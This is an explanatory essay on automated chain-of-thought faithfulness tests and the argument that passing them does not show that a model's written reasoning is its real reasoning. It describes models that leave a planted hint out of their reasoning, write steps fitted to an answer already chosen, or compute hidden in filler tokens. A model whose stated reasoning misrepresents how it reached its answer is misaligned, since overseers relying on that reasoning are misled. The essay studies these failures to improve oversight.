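# Why passing an automated faithfulness test does not certify model reasoning

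## What an automated faithfulness test does

A language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly adding a token, which is a word or part of a word. Around 2022, researchers found that many models do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called the model's chain of thought, and its parts, usually single sentences, are its written steps. Asked "What does 5! equal?", a model might write that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, then that the product is 120, and then give 120 as its answer.

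Such a text may be a record of how the model arrived at 120. The model processes its written steps before it produces the answer, so they can affect the answer. But the model may instead have arrived at 120 as soon as it processed the question, and then written a derivation to fit. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which happened.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that much later work quotes. The paper covers explanations of language systems in general, but its definition applies unchanged to chains of thought. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. The judge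 would be better off with an unconvincing explanation than with a convincing one that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast.

Faithfulness also differs from correctness. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down, and gives the wrong answer that follows from it, its written reasoning is faithful but incorrect. A model can also give the right answer with a proof it never used, and that proof is unfaithful. For these reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by human ratings of an explanation's quality or by comparison with the right answers. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and prefer to describe faithfulness as a matter of degree.

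Nobody has a separate record of the model's reasoning to compare with the written reasoning, which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a key limitation of their own work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They work out how the answer should respond to some change if the written reasoning were the real reasoning, then make the change, rerun the model, and compare. An automated faithfulness test follows this procedure without a person in the loop and scores the response as a pass or a fail, or on a scale.

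A faithfulness test can change any of four things: the input, the written steps, the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

### Changing the input

Some tests change the input by planting a clue in it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by reordering the options in the worked examples before a multiple-choice question, so that the right answer was always "(A)". Other tests state the clue outright, for instance by attributing answer (A) to a Stanford professor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment of this type in 2025 and likened it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam.

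In a hint test, the tester runs each question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer, because the chain of thought need not mention a hint that the model ignored. In those cases, the chain of thought passes if it mentions the hint. Another language model usually checks this.

A counterfactual word edit works on the same principle, but it searches for an influence instead of planting a known one. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and that write a short explanation of the verdict. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, the second was "A tall person in a suit", and the model's verdict was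 neutral. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the verdict to contradiction, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person". The explanation failed because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the verdict. To pass, an explanation must include at least one of the inserted words.

The editor in this test is a trained neural network that tries four candidate insertions at each of four positions. Atanasova and colleagues warn that their measure is incomplete, partly because it depends on how good the editor is. An unfaithful explanation can pass because the editor never tried the word that would have exposed it.

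In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) have the model under test make the edit. In their example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rejects a candidate for a software job. The tester then asks it for an edit to the résumé, of five words or fewer, that would make it say yes, and it changes a biology degree to a computer science degree. The tester submits the edited résumé in a fresh session, and the model passes if it says yes. In the same session, it might say yes only because the tester had asked for an edit that would produce that answer.

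### Changing the written steps

When people talk about tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, they usually mean those of Lanham and colleagues, who altered a model's reasoning while leaving the question unchanged. They devised four such interventions and tested them on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In *early answering*, the tester cuts off the chain of thought after some sentence and immediately asks for the final answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences probably did not decide it. The model passes if cutting the reasoning short changes its answer. In the factorial example, a model cut off after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" might say 50, which would suggest that it needed the next line.

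In *adding mistakes*, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the tested model continues from there. One question said that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and the tested model had correctly worked out 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. Continuing from the false figure, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of its earlier 7.2%. This counts as a pass, because an error in the written steps should change an answer that depends on them. The researchers checked the inserted mistakes and found at least 80% of them plausible. Some of the rest may have given the tested model little reason to change its answer.

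*Paraphrasing* has the opposite pass condition to adding mistakes, in that the answer should stay the same. A model that cannot see the question rewords the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the tested model writes the rest. Lanham and colleagues scored this test by whether accuracy dropped. A drop would suggest that the answer had partly depended on something in the exact wording that a human reader could not see. The two tests complement each other, since a model that changed its answer at every disturbance, whatever the content, would do very well on added mistakes and badly on paraphrases.

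Finally, the *filler tokens* test replaces the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. The model passes if it is no more accurate with the dots than with no reasoning. If it is more accurate, it is using the extra tokens for computation that the text does not show.

The results are now mostly of historical interest, though people still cite them. How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied widely by task. The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This dependence had little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers were more sensitive to truncation than on any other task except AQuA. Unfortunately,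 the larger model usually depended less on its reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, and filler tokens did not improve it.

That last finding has since gone out of date, so a pass on this test in 2023 applies only to the models of that time. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had already warned against extrapolating the finding to larger models. In December 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics problems it had to answer without written reasoning.

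### Changing the parameters

If a tester deletes a written step stating that metals conduct heat, or replaces it with a falsehood, the model can still draw on the same fact from its training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore target the model's knowledge rather than the text. They split the chain of thought into sentences and adjust the model's parameters until it becomes less likely to produce the content words of one sentence. Then they ask the altered model to answer the original question without a chain of thought. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time.

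If $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)*}$ the answer after the model has unlearned step $r_i$, the chain of thought passes when

$$\exists\, r_i \ \text{such that}\ y \neq y^{(i)*}$$

A whole chain passes if it contains even one step whose removal changes the answer. In one case with Llama 3 8B, one round of unlearning moved all of the model's probability from its first answer to two of the alternatives.

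A changed answer would mean little if the procedure had damaged the model, so Tutek and colleagues added controls. They measured how far the probability of the targeted step fell, and they checked the model's other answers and its general knowledge. Answers to 20 other questions from the same set stayed the same roughly 95% of the time or more, and scores on a general knowledge exam held steady. The test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, so it excludes every case in which writing the steps changed the answer.

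The researchers also ran the added-mistakes test on the same material, and the two tests often disagreed. For Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 44% of chains passed the unlearning test and 18% passed the added-mistakes test. For Microsoft's Phi-3 on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, 22% passed the unlearning test and 50% passed the added-mistakes test. Tutek and colleagues explain this kind of difference by distinguishing contextual faithfulness, which is the text's influence on the answer, from parametric faithfulness, which is the text's match with what the parameters hold, and a chain of thought can have one without the other.

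### Changing the activations

The most recent tests alter the model's computation while it is running. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small open models a list of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and a question that takes several lookups in a row, with the result of each lookup written out as a step. They then ran the model on a second version of the list, with one fact changed so that one lookup led to a different name, and recorded its activations at the point where it wrote that name. Finally, they reran the original version and replaced the activations at the corresponding point with the recorded ones, a technique known as activation patching.

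The researchers constructed the facts themselves, so they knew which final answer the substituted name should lead to. They counted a pass only if the model gave exactly that answer. This is stricter than accepting any changed answer, since the substitution could change the answer just by disrupting the model. About three quarters of the written steps passed in Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two models.

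The test in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes internal features instead of swapping them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to find those that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. It then switches off the shared features in the direct run. If the direct answer depended on them, the direct answer and the written reasoning share at least some internal computation.

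### One framework from start to finish

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, describes a framework that strings the whole procedure together for agents, meaning language models that work through a task over several steps. One case from its logs concerns global warming. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o writes its reasoning and an answer, $a$. The framework selects a step, which in the published experiments is always the first one. A second model, the critic, writes a contradiction of that step; in this case the new premise denied that humans cause climate change. The critic can also reverse a fact, negate a premise or swap cause and effect, but the experiments used only a flip of the logic. The framework puts the contradiction where the original step stood, and the agent continues from there, writing all the later steps anew and ending with a second answer, $a^*$. A third model, Claude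 3.7 Sonnet, then rates how similar the two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

where $S$ is that similarity rating. In the global warming case $S$ was 0.9698, so $\phi$ was about 0.03: the agent began from a denial of its own premise and came to practically the same conclusion. The framework records a violation when $S$ exceeds one threshold and the strength of the contradiction exceeds another. Over a whole set of questions it reports the average $\phi$ (expected faithfulness) and the share of violations (violation density, $\rho$).

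Language models write the reasoning, the contradiction and the continuation, and a language model judges the result. Ordinary code only picks the step, applies the thresholds and takes averages. A weak contradiction from the critic or a poor rating from the judge therefore affects the score directly. Khanzadeh does not name the critic model, give values for the thresholds or explain how to measure the strength of a contradiction.

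The reported averages were 0.329 for mathematics and logic, 0.062 for general knowledge and 0.030 for science, with violation rates of 20%, 92% and 96%. These figures need caution because Khanzadeh reports 500 questions in one place and 30 audited chains in another, and the rates cannot come from 30 chains. A rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 chains and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, for a total of 35 without counting mathematics and logic. The score is also hard to interpret. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often detects the contradiction in a later step and returns to its original view. If it does so in writing, the final answer may follow from the written steps, including the corrections, but the framework still records a violation.

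### What a pass refers to

The tests above have very different pass conditions. Depending on the test, the answer has to change, change to a particular value, stay the same, or come with a mention of what changed it. Some tests also cover the whole chain of thought, while others cover a single step. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) draws this distinction and points out that whole-chain tests do not show how much the model depends on each step. For example, a model could pass early answering because its answer depends on only one sentence out of six.

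*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) questions whether such tests measure faithfulness at all or only self-consistency, the agreement of a model's outputs with one another. Lanham and colleagues meant each of their tests to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and none of them to be conclusive. But readers may take a score labeled "faithfulness" to mean more than that. The tester has observed how an answer responded to a particular change, while faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it, concerns the process that produced the original answer before the change.

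## The argument from a passed test to a claim about reasoning

When an inserted mistake changed a model's answer, Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model was "likely not ignoring" its chain of thought. The result supports that conclusion, and they claimed little more. They wrote that reasoning can still be unfaithful when the answer depends on it, though in fewer ways. People who treat written reasoning as an explanation usually need the stronger conclusion that the model reached its answer through the written steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 217 made central claims that hold only if the written reasoning reflects the model's internal computation.

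A passed test can be part of an argument for the stronger conclusion, but most of that argument has to come from elsewhere.

### The six premises

Take a test that edits one written step and reruns the model. Written out in full, the argument from a pass to the stronger conclusion looks like this:

1. Editing a written step changed the answer.
2. The content of the step caused the change, and not the disturbance of having the text altered.
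3. The answer depended on the step in the same way in the original, unedited run.
4. Nothing that the written steps leave out mattered materially to the answer.
5. The model did not choose the steps to fit an answer it had already reached.
6. What holds in the tested cases also holds in the untested ones.

Therefore, the written reasoning is the model's reasoning.

The tester observes only premise 1, that two runs with different texts gave different answers. The other five premises are about why the answers differed, what happened in the original run, or what would happen in runs nobody has made.

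Premise 2 is needed because replacing "42" with "48" does more than change the step's content. It also leaves the model with a text it would not have written, which may contradict the surrounding lines. The model might change its answer because of the contradiction rather than because it used the number.

Premise 3 is the step from the edited run back to the original one, and there is some evidence that the difference between the two runs matters. In Qwen3-4B, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane got the predicted new answer from 88.2% of text edits but only 76.9% of activation swaps on the same problems. They suggest that after a text edit the model may simply be rereading a transcript that the edit made inconsistent.

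The word "materially" keeps premise 4 from being too strict. A language model performs a great many internal operations to work out 7 × 6, and nobody expects it to write them all down. Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it is a simplified causal account of the computation that includes all the important factors and relates them correctly. An omission violates the premise if a reader would need the missing information, such as a hint in the prompt, to understand why the model gave its answer.

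Premise 5 rules out steps that the model wrote to fit an answer it had already chosen. Such steps can still pass the test, because the model may follow them when it gives its final answer, and editing them can then change that answer. Reasoning can also fail premise 5 while satisfying premise 4. For example, a model that writes "The note says 282, so here is a sum that gives 282" has fitted its steps to an answer but has left out nothing important. This is why Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning produced after the fact can still be faithful.

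Anyone who relies on an unedited chain of thought needs premise 6, and in practice nearly every chain of thought is unedited. The premise is needed even within a single chain, because a pass on the second step does not show whether the fourth would pass.

Barez and colleagues instead ask for four properties: the steps are causally relevant, the conclusion causally depends on them, they are complete, and they are sound, meaning that they follow correct standards of reasoning. Editing a step bears most directly on relevance. Their example of an irrelevant step is one that could be replaced by its negation without changing the answer. Completeness is premise 4, and their notion of dependence, which excludes ulterior motives and rationalizations, largely overlaps with premise 5. Soundness has no counterpart among the six premises, because faithful reasoning can be incorrect. Barez and colleagues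 also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since the model can itself reason incorrectly, but this is not quite consistent with their calling the four properties jointly necessary.

Each of the five unobserved premises is plausible. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading reasoning on naturally worded prompts. It describes the cases it found as real but rare, and says most chains are faithful and informative. Someone might therefore have good grounds to believe all five premises in a particular case. But small doubts about each premise add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

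### Three systems that pass the same test

Suppose three systems receive the question "What is 47 × 6?" in a prompt that also contains a note with the number 282 on it. Each system writes "240 + 42 = 282" and answers 282.

System A computes its answer from the steps. It multiplies 40 by 6 and 7 by 6, writes down the two products and adds them. It does not use the note.

System B does the same, but it also makes a rough estimate, 50 × 6 = 300, which it never writes down. If the written sum is far from 300, B rejects it and silently calculates again.

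System C takes 282 from the note. It writes 240, then writes 42 because that brings the sum to 282. It then reads its answer off the written sum.

The tester now changes 42 to 48, deletes everything after it, and lets each system continue. A adds 240 and 48 and answers 288. B also gets 288, checks that it is close enough to 300, and keeps it. C has already chosen its steps, so it only adds them up, and it also answers 288. All three pass, even if the tester requires the exact answer that the edited step implies. But the argument's conclusion is true only of A, because B left out a check that it was running throughout, and C presented steps as a calculation when it had chosen them to match a note.

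Other changes do separate the systems:

| What the tester changes | A answers | B answers | C answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 282 | 282 | 282 |
| 42 becomes 48 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| 42 becomes 420 | 660 | 282 | 660 |
| The note becomes 292, and the system writes new steps | 282 | 282 | 292 |

The larger edit exposes B, because B rejects 660 as too far from 300. It doesn't expose C, which has no estimate to compare with and adds whatever numbers it is given. To expose C, the tester has to change the note and let the system write its steps again. C then writes "240 + 52 = 292". Both parts are necessary. If the tester changed the note but kept the old steps, C would add 240 and 42 and answer 282, just like A.

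It is useful to put the original test in terms of probability. Add a System D, which decides on 282 immediately and pays no attention to its written steps. D still answers 282 after the edit, so it fails. Someone who started out thinking that the four systems were equally likely, at 25% each, should now give D no chance and the other three 33% each. The probability that the written reasoning is the real reasoning has gone from 25% to 33%, and all of this gain comes from ruling out D. Between A and B, the result changes nothing:

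$$\frac{P(A \mid 288)}{P(B \mid 288)} = \frac{P(288 \mid A)}{P(288 \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both systems were certain to answer 288, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The same is true for A and C. Repeating the test with 47 or 49 in place of 48 would not distinguish the systems either, since all three would again give the same answers.

The tests in the lower half of the table work because the tester thought of the estimate and the note beforehand. A version of B that accepted anything within 500 of its estimate would answer 660 and pass the larger edit too. A tester who ran every test in the table would have good evidence against these alternatives to A, but none against any that nobody had thought of.

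B's omission matters little to a reader who only wants to know where 282 came from, because the estimate did not rule out 282 in the original run and B would have given the same answer without it. The omission matters a lot to a reader who wants to know what B would do after a serious error in the written arithmetic, because the text suggests that B would carry the error into its answer.

C resembles a case Barez and colleagues use to explain causal dependence. A model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model works out the third side correctly, but copies the false line in its last step and concludes 32 without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues say that in this case the written steps are not the fundamental reasons for the conclusion. But someone who changed 32 to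 35 in the last step might well get 35 as the answer, and would then record that the answer depends on that step. Both descriptions can be right, because the answer can depend on the written line while the line itself comes from the hint.

They also think that testers can detect a hint's influence from outside by changing the prompt, but can detect a hidden shortcut that leaves behind a coherent text only by examining the model's internals. B is a partial exception, because its shortcut can be detected from outside, but only after an edit large enough to make it conflict with the written steps.

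The three systems also count against what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, which they found underlies much of the work on faithfulness. The assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg stated it so that others could examine it, and left whether it is true to later work. If "the same predictions" means the predictions in one test, A, B and C show that the assumption is false. It is also false if the phrase covers all possible inputs. A program that multiplies by repeated addition, such as adding 47 six times, and one that multiplies digit by digit agree on every product but calculate differently.

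### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Researchers disagree about whether these tests should be called faithfulness tests. Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that they should not. The tests available to them compared outputs before and after a change without examining the process inside the model, so in their view a pass establishes only self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. One part of a model could produce the answer and another the explanation, and the two might not even share parameters.

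They add that a positive verdict on any single explanation can only be temporary, because the tester may not yet have found the edit that reveals an inconsistency. They compare the tester to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours before finding an inconsistency in the story. They also give an example from language research, in which systems were trained to judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise. The systems did well when given both sentences, and researchers took some time to notice that they could also reach the right verdict from the conclusion alone, because of a bias in the data.

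To support the argument, Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with explanations, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% on a test that plants a suggested answer to 65% on counterfactual word edits. On the same data, GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 0% on early answering and added mistakes, and 100% on paraphrasing. GPT-2's answers hardly change after any sort of edit, so it fails tests that require the answer to change and passes tests that require it to stay the same.

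These numbers are good evidence that the tests do not all estimate the same quantity, but weaker evidence that the tests are unrelated to faithfulness, since a model can have the failing that one test is designed to detect without having the failings that the others are designed to detect.

Parcalabescu and Frank also built a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which does not need any edits to the input. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among those who contributed to it. For each input token $j$ they calculate its contribution $\phi_j$ to the model's answer and turn it into a share of the total:

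$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

They do the same for every token of the explanation and take the average. This gives one profile of the input for the answer and one for the explanation, and the score is high when the two are similar. A low score suggests that the model used different parts of the question to answer than to explain itself. Parcalabescu and Frank still class CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency. They are right to be careful, because a model can use the same words for both the answer and the explanation but process them quite differently.

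*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) argues in reply that if changing an input changes the model's output, the tester has learned something about the model's true reasoning process, namely that it depends on that input in the current context. The tester can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. On this view, the term "self-consistency" understates what the test shows, because the tester learns about a cause of the output and not only whether two statements agree.

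Their own test shows what such a check involves. They insert a word into a question and measure how far the model's probabilities move:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer before and after the insertion. In one example, the text described a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model had to judge the sentence "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the text moved Llama 2 70B from 75% on "neutral" to 94% on "contradiction", a shift of 0.70. The model's new explanation was that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny. Siegel and colleagues then calculate, over many insertions, whether explanations mention the inserted word more often when it shifted the probabilities more.

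They use a correlation because the original counterfactual edit test has a loophole. An explanation that repeats the whole question will always mention the inserted word, so it can never fail. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers after giving them, its explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, repeated large parts of the question whether or not those parts had affected the answer. They left out an influential word in 24% of cases, compared with 29% on e-SNLI, so the original test makes the ECQA explanations look slightly better. But the correlation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar method to whole concepts instead of single words, comparing each concept's measured effect on the answer with the effect that the model's explanations imply.

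Siegel and colleagues also reject the idea that looking inside the model makes a test reliable. Parcalabescu and Frank had compared an internal test to a lie detector that picks up signs a suspect cannot easily suppress. Siegel and colleagues point to Contrast Consistent Search, a 2022 method that searched a model's activations for signs that it was giving an answer it "knew" was false. Later work found that the method often picked out features unrelated to knowledge.

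The arithmetic example supports this point. Suppose the tester leaves the text alone and replaces the activations for 42 with activations for 48. A, B and C all answer 288, as they did after the text edit. The internal test reduces the worry about disturbance, since the model no longer has a strange sentence to react to, but it cannot distinguish the three systems. The shared internal features in the test from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* would not establish that the written steps are complete either. An internal method that traced 282 back to the note would expose C, and so would changing the note from outside, but both require the tester to examine the note's influence.

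Parcalabescu and Frank therefore show that passing an output-level test does not entail a faithful explanation, and that a score on one test cannot substitute for a score on another. Siegel and colleagues show that a pass can still be evidence about the real process, because an influence on the answer is part of that process. These claims are compatible because Premise 1 describes only one dependence, while the conclusion describes everything that mattered to the answer.

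However, the reply works better for tests that change the input than for tests that change the written steps. In the horse example, the model wrote its explanation after the insertion, so the explanation and the dependence belong to the same run. When a tester changes 42 to 48, the test shows dependence in the edited run, but the explanation being judged comes from the original run. The phrase "in the current context" then covers only the edited text, and a conclusion about the original still requires premise 3. Siegel and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They distinguish an answer's dependence on its written steps from the accuracy of an explanation, and they note that a model might depend on its text while using words differently from people.

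Calling all of this self-consistency also hides the difference between an answer that agrees with the reasoning and one that responds properly when the reasoning is changed. *RFEval* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning and answer took the same position without intervention. They nearly always did, with scores of about 0.99 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Scores for faithfulness under intervention were lower. Coherence is evidently easier to achieve than a proper response to changed reasoning, so passing an intervention test is stronger evidence than coherence alone.

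Parcalabescu and Frank's strongest complaint may be that nobody has a ground truth to check the tests against. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) partly addresses this by editing models to create pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other. A test's diagnosticity is the share of these pairs in which it scores the more faithful explanation higher. Diagnosticity can show that one test is better than another, at least on models edited for the purpose, but it does not supply a ground truth for an answer from an ordinary model.

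The choice of word could matter more if developers train models to pass these tests. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count chain-of-thought faithfulness tests among the forms of self-consistency and propose using them as training objectives. In their version, the trainer changes a factor that the chain of thought called decisive and penalizes the model if its behaviour does not change to match. This would penalize System C if the trainer changed the question to 47 × 7 and left the note alone, because C would still answer 282. By contrast, an objective that rewarded answers for following edited steps would reward C fully. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training can settle on useless solutions that satisfy the metric, and suggest combining it with ordinary training for helpfulness. The helpfulness training would not correct C, because C already answers the original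 question correctly.

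## How editing the text can overstate a step's role

Suppose a prompt contains invented facts, including "The mentor of Blick is Sorn", "The neighbour of Sorn is Tavo" and "The neighbour of Grem is Plun". When asked for the neighbour of Blick's mentor, a model writes "Step 1: Sorn. Step 2: Tavo" and answers Tavo. A tester changes Sorn to Grem in Step 1, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model writes "Step 2: Plun" and answers Plun, as the edit implies.

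According to premise 2, the content of step 1 caused this change, and according to premise 3, the original answer depended on "Sorn" in the same way. But the model might have done both lookups internally while it processed the question, and written down Sorn and Tavo only afterwards. After the edit, the transcript conflicts with the model's earlier result. If the model follows the transcript and continues from "Grem", it passes the test. This shows that the model can work from a written step, but not that it did so originally.

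Editing step 2 makes the test even easier to pass. With Tavo changed to Plun, the new answer is already written in the text, and the model only has to copy it. In the original run, the same internal lookup might have produced both the written "Tavo" and the final "Tavo", without either causing the other.

The model would almost never write a line like "Step 1: Grem" by itself, so what it does after such a line may also be weak evidence of what it does after its own lines.

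### How models treat edited text

If a model recognized the tampering, it might change its behaviour for that reason alone. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open reasoning models that their chain of thought might have been modified and asked whether it had. Half of the chains had been modified, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models usually did only slightly better than that, even when the second half of the chain was missing, and without the warning they did no better than chance. They were good at finding an irrelevant extra step when told that the chain contained one, succeeding between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on a set of exam questions, depending on the model.

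This makes it unlikely that these models were deliberately responding to a test. It is weaker evidence that edits don't disturb their processing, because a model might react to a contradiction without being able to report that someone had put it there. Napa and colleagues also inserted, deleted, paraphrased and replaced reasoning, but did not try swapping one value for a false one, as faithfulness tests typically do.

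Models do not automatically follow an altered transcript. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks in which the model fills in an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a record of a program's variables, and a fixed rule turns that structure into an answer. The researchers edited the structure, so the rule determined the new right answer, and asked the model to answer again. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 open models tested, gave the implied answer 83% of the time when the structure was a rubric for chemistry answers, but only 17% of the time when it was a record of variables. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could probably work out the output directly and ignore the record.

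The models followed edits more often when the edits made a correct structure wrong than when they corrected a wrong one. Models may therefore pass a test that only inserts mistakes, like the one by Lanham and colleagues, more often than a test that inserts corrections. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the structures that needed correcting came from cases the models had already got wrong, which may have been harder.

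Somov and colleagues also let models hand the structure to an external tool, which applied the rule and returned the answer. Without the tool, models' answers matched their own structure before the edit much more often than both before and after it, with an average gap of 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. With the tool, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. The researchers infer that many of the failures without the tool came from difficulty applying the rule. But with the tool, a model only had to copy the edited structure into its request to pass the test, no matter how it had reached its original answer.

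### Activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the tester saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the tester replaces one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that can determine the answer.

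What a swap shows depends on its direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put altered activations into a correct run. In the example above, they would save the activations for "Grem" after one of the successive layers through which the model processes every token, and substitute them where the model writes "Sorn". The text still reads "Sorn", and the step passes only if the answer is Plun.

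The experiment used 250 questions, 50 for each chain length from two to six lookups, with invented names so that the model could not know the facts from training. It included only runs with a correct answer in exactly the right format, and for each step it also included the corresponding text edit.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs, out of 250 | 224 | 120 |
| Text edits that led to the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |
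| Patches that led to the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Reported gap, in percentage points | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Patching at two lookups | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Patching at six lookups | 75–79% | 29.7% |

The gap in the larger model is not due to chance. Among the 851 steps that received both interventions, 111 changed the answer as predicted only under editing and 14 only under patching. If both were equally effective, those 125 steps should have split about evenly. By subtraction, about 75% of the steps passed both tests. The smaller model's two rates differ by 12.8 points, but the reported gap is 9.9, perhaps because it covers only steps that received both interventions.

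In Qwen3-4B, the gap between the editing and patching rates was 20.2 points at two lookups and 6.6 points at six. The patching rate hardly varied with the number of lookups, so the gap must have narrowed because the editing rate fell, from at least 95% to between 82% and 86%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness most on easy questions, where fluent reasoning inspires the most confidence.

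Copying could explain part of this. The researchers made 873 text edits to Qwen3-4B's steps, but the 250 questions have only 750 steps that are not the last in their chain, so they must have edited some last steps. Half of the steps in a two-lookup chain are last steps, compared with a sixth in a six-lookup chain. Short chains therefore give the model more opportunities to copy an edited name straight into its answer. The researchers do not report separate pass rates for last steps, which would show how much copying matters.

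The smaller model's results are harder to interpret. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that its written steps become mere narration as the chains get longer. But the model would also fail if it read the new name and then made a mistake in one of the remaining lookups, which is more likely in a longer chain. Fewer than half of its runs were usable.

This evidence all comes from a short preprint that tested two small models from the same family on a single type of artificial task. Results might be quite different for ordinary mathematics or programming.

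### Whether patching is the truer standard

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the patching rate as the causal measure and the editing rate as an overstatement of it, but their own data leave room for doubt. To check the method, they patched the relevant fact in the prompt instead of the written step, and let the model write its whole chain again. The model then gave the predicted answer in 83% of cases. They say that patching a written step achieves about 96% of this ceiling, but their patching rate of 76.9% is about 93% of it. Even their best result, 78.3% at an earlier layer, is only 94%.

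More importantly, the model cannot answer these questions without the facts in the prompt. When it answered correctly and patching the fact did not produce the predicted change, the likeliest explanation is that patching failed to transmit the new information properly, or that the model slipped later on. Suppose that patching misses real dependence on written steps at the same rate. The corrected figure would then be

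$$\frac{76.9\%}{0.83} \approx 93\%$$

which is higher than the 88.2% from text editing. The assumption could easily be wrong, because patching a fact and patching a written step are different operations. But it shows that the 11.4-point gap could be due to patching understating a step's role, and not only to editing overstating it.

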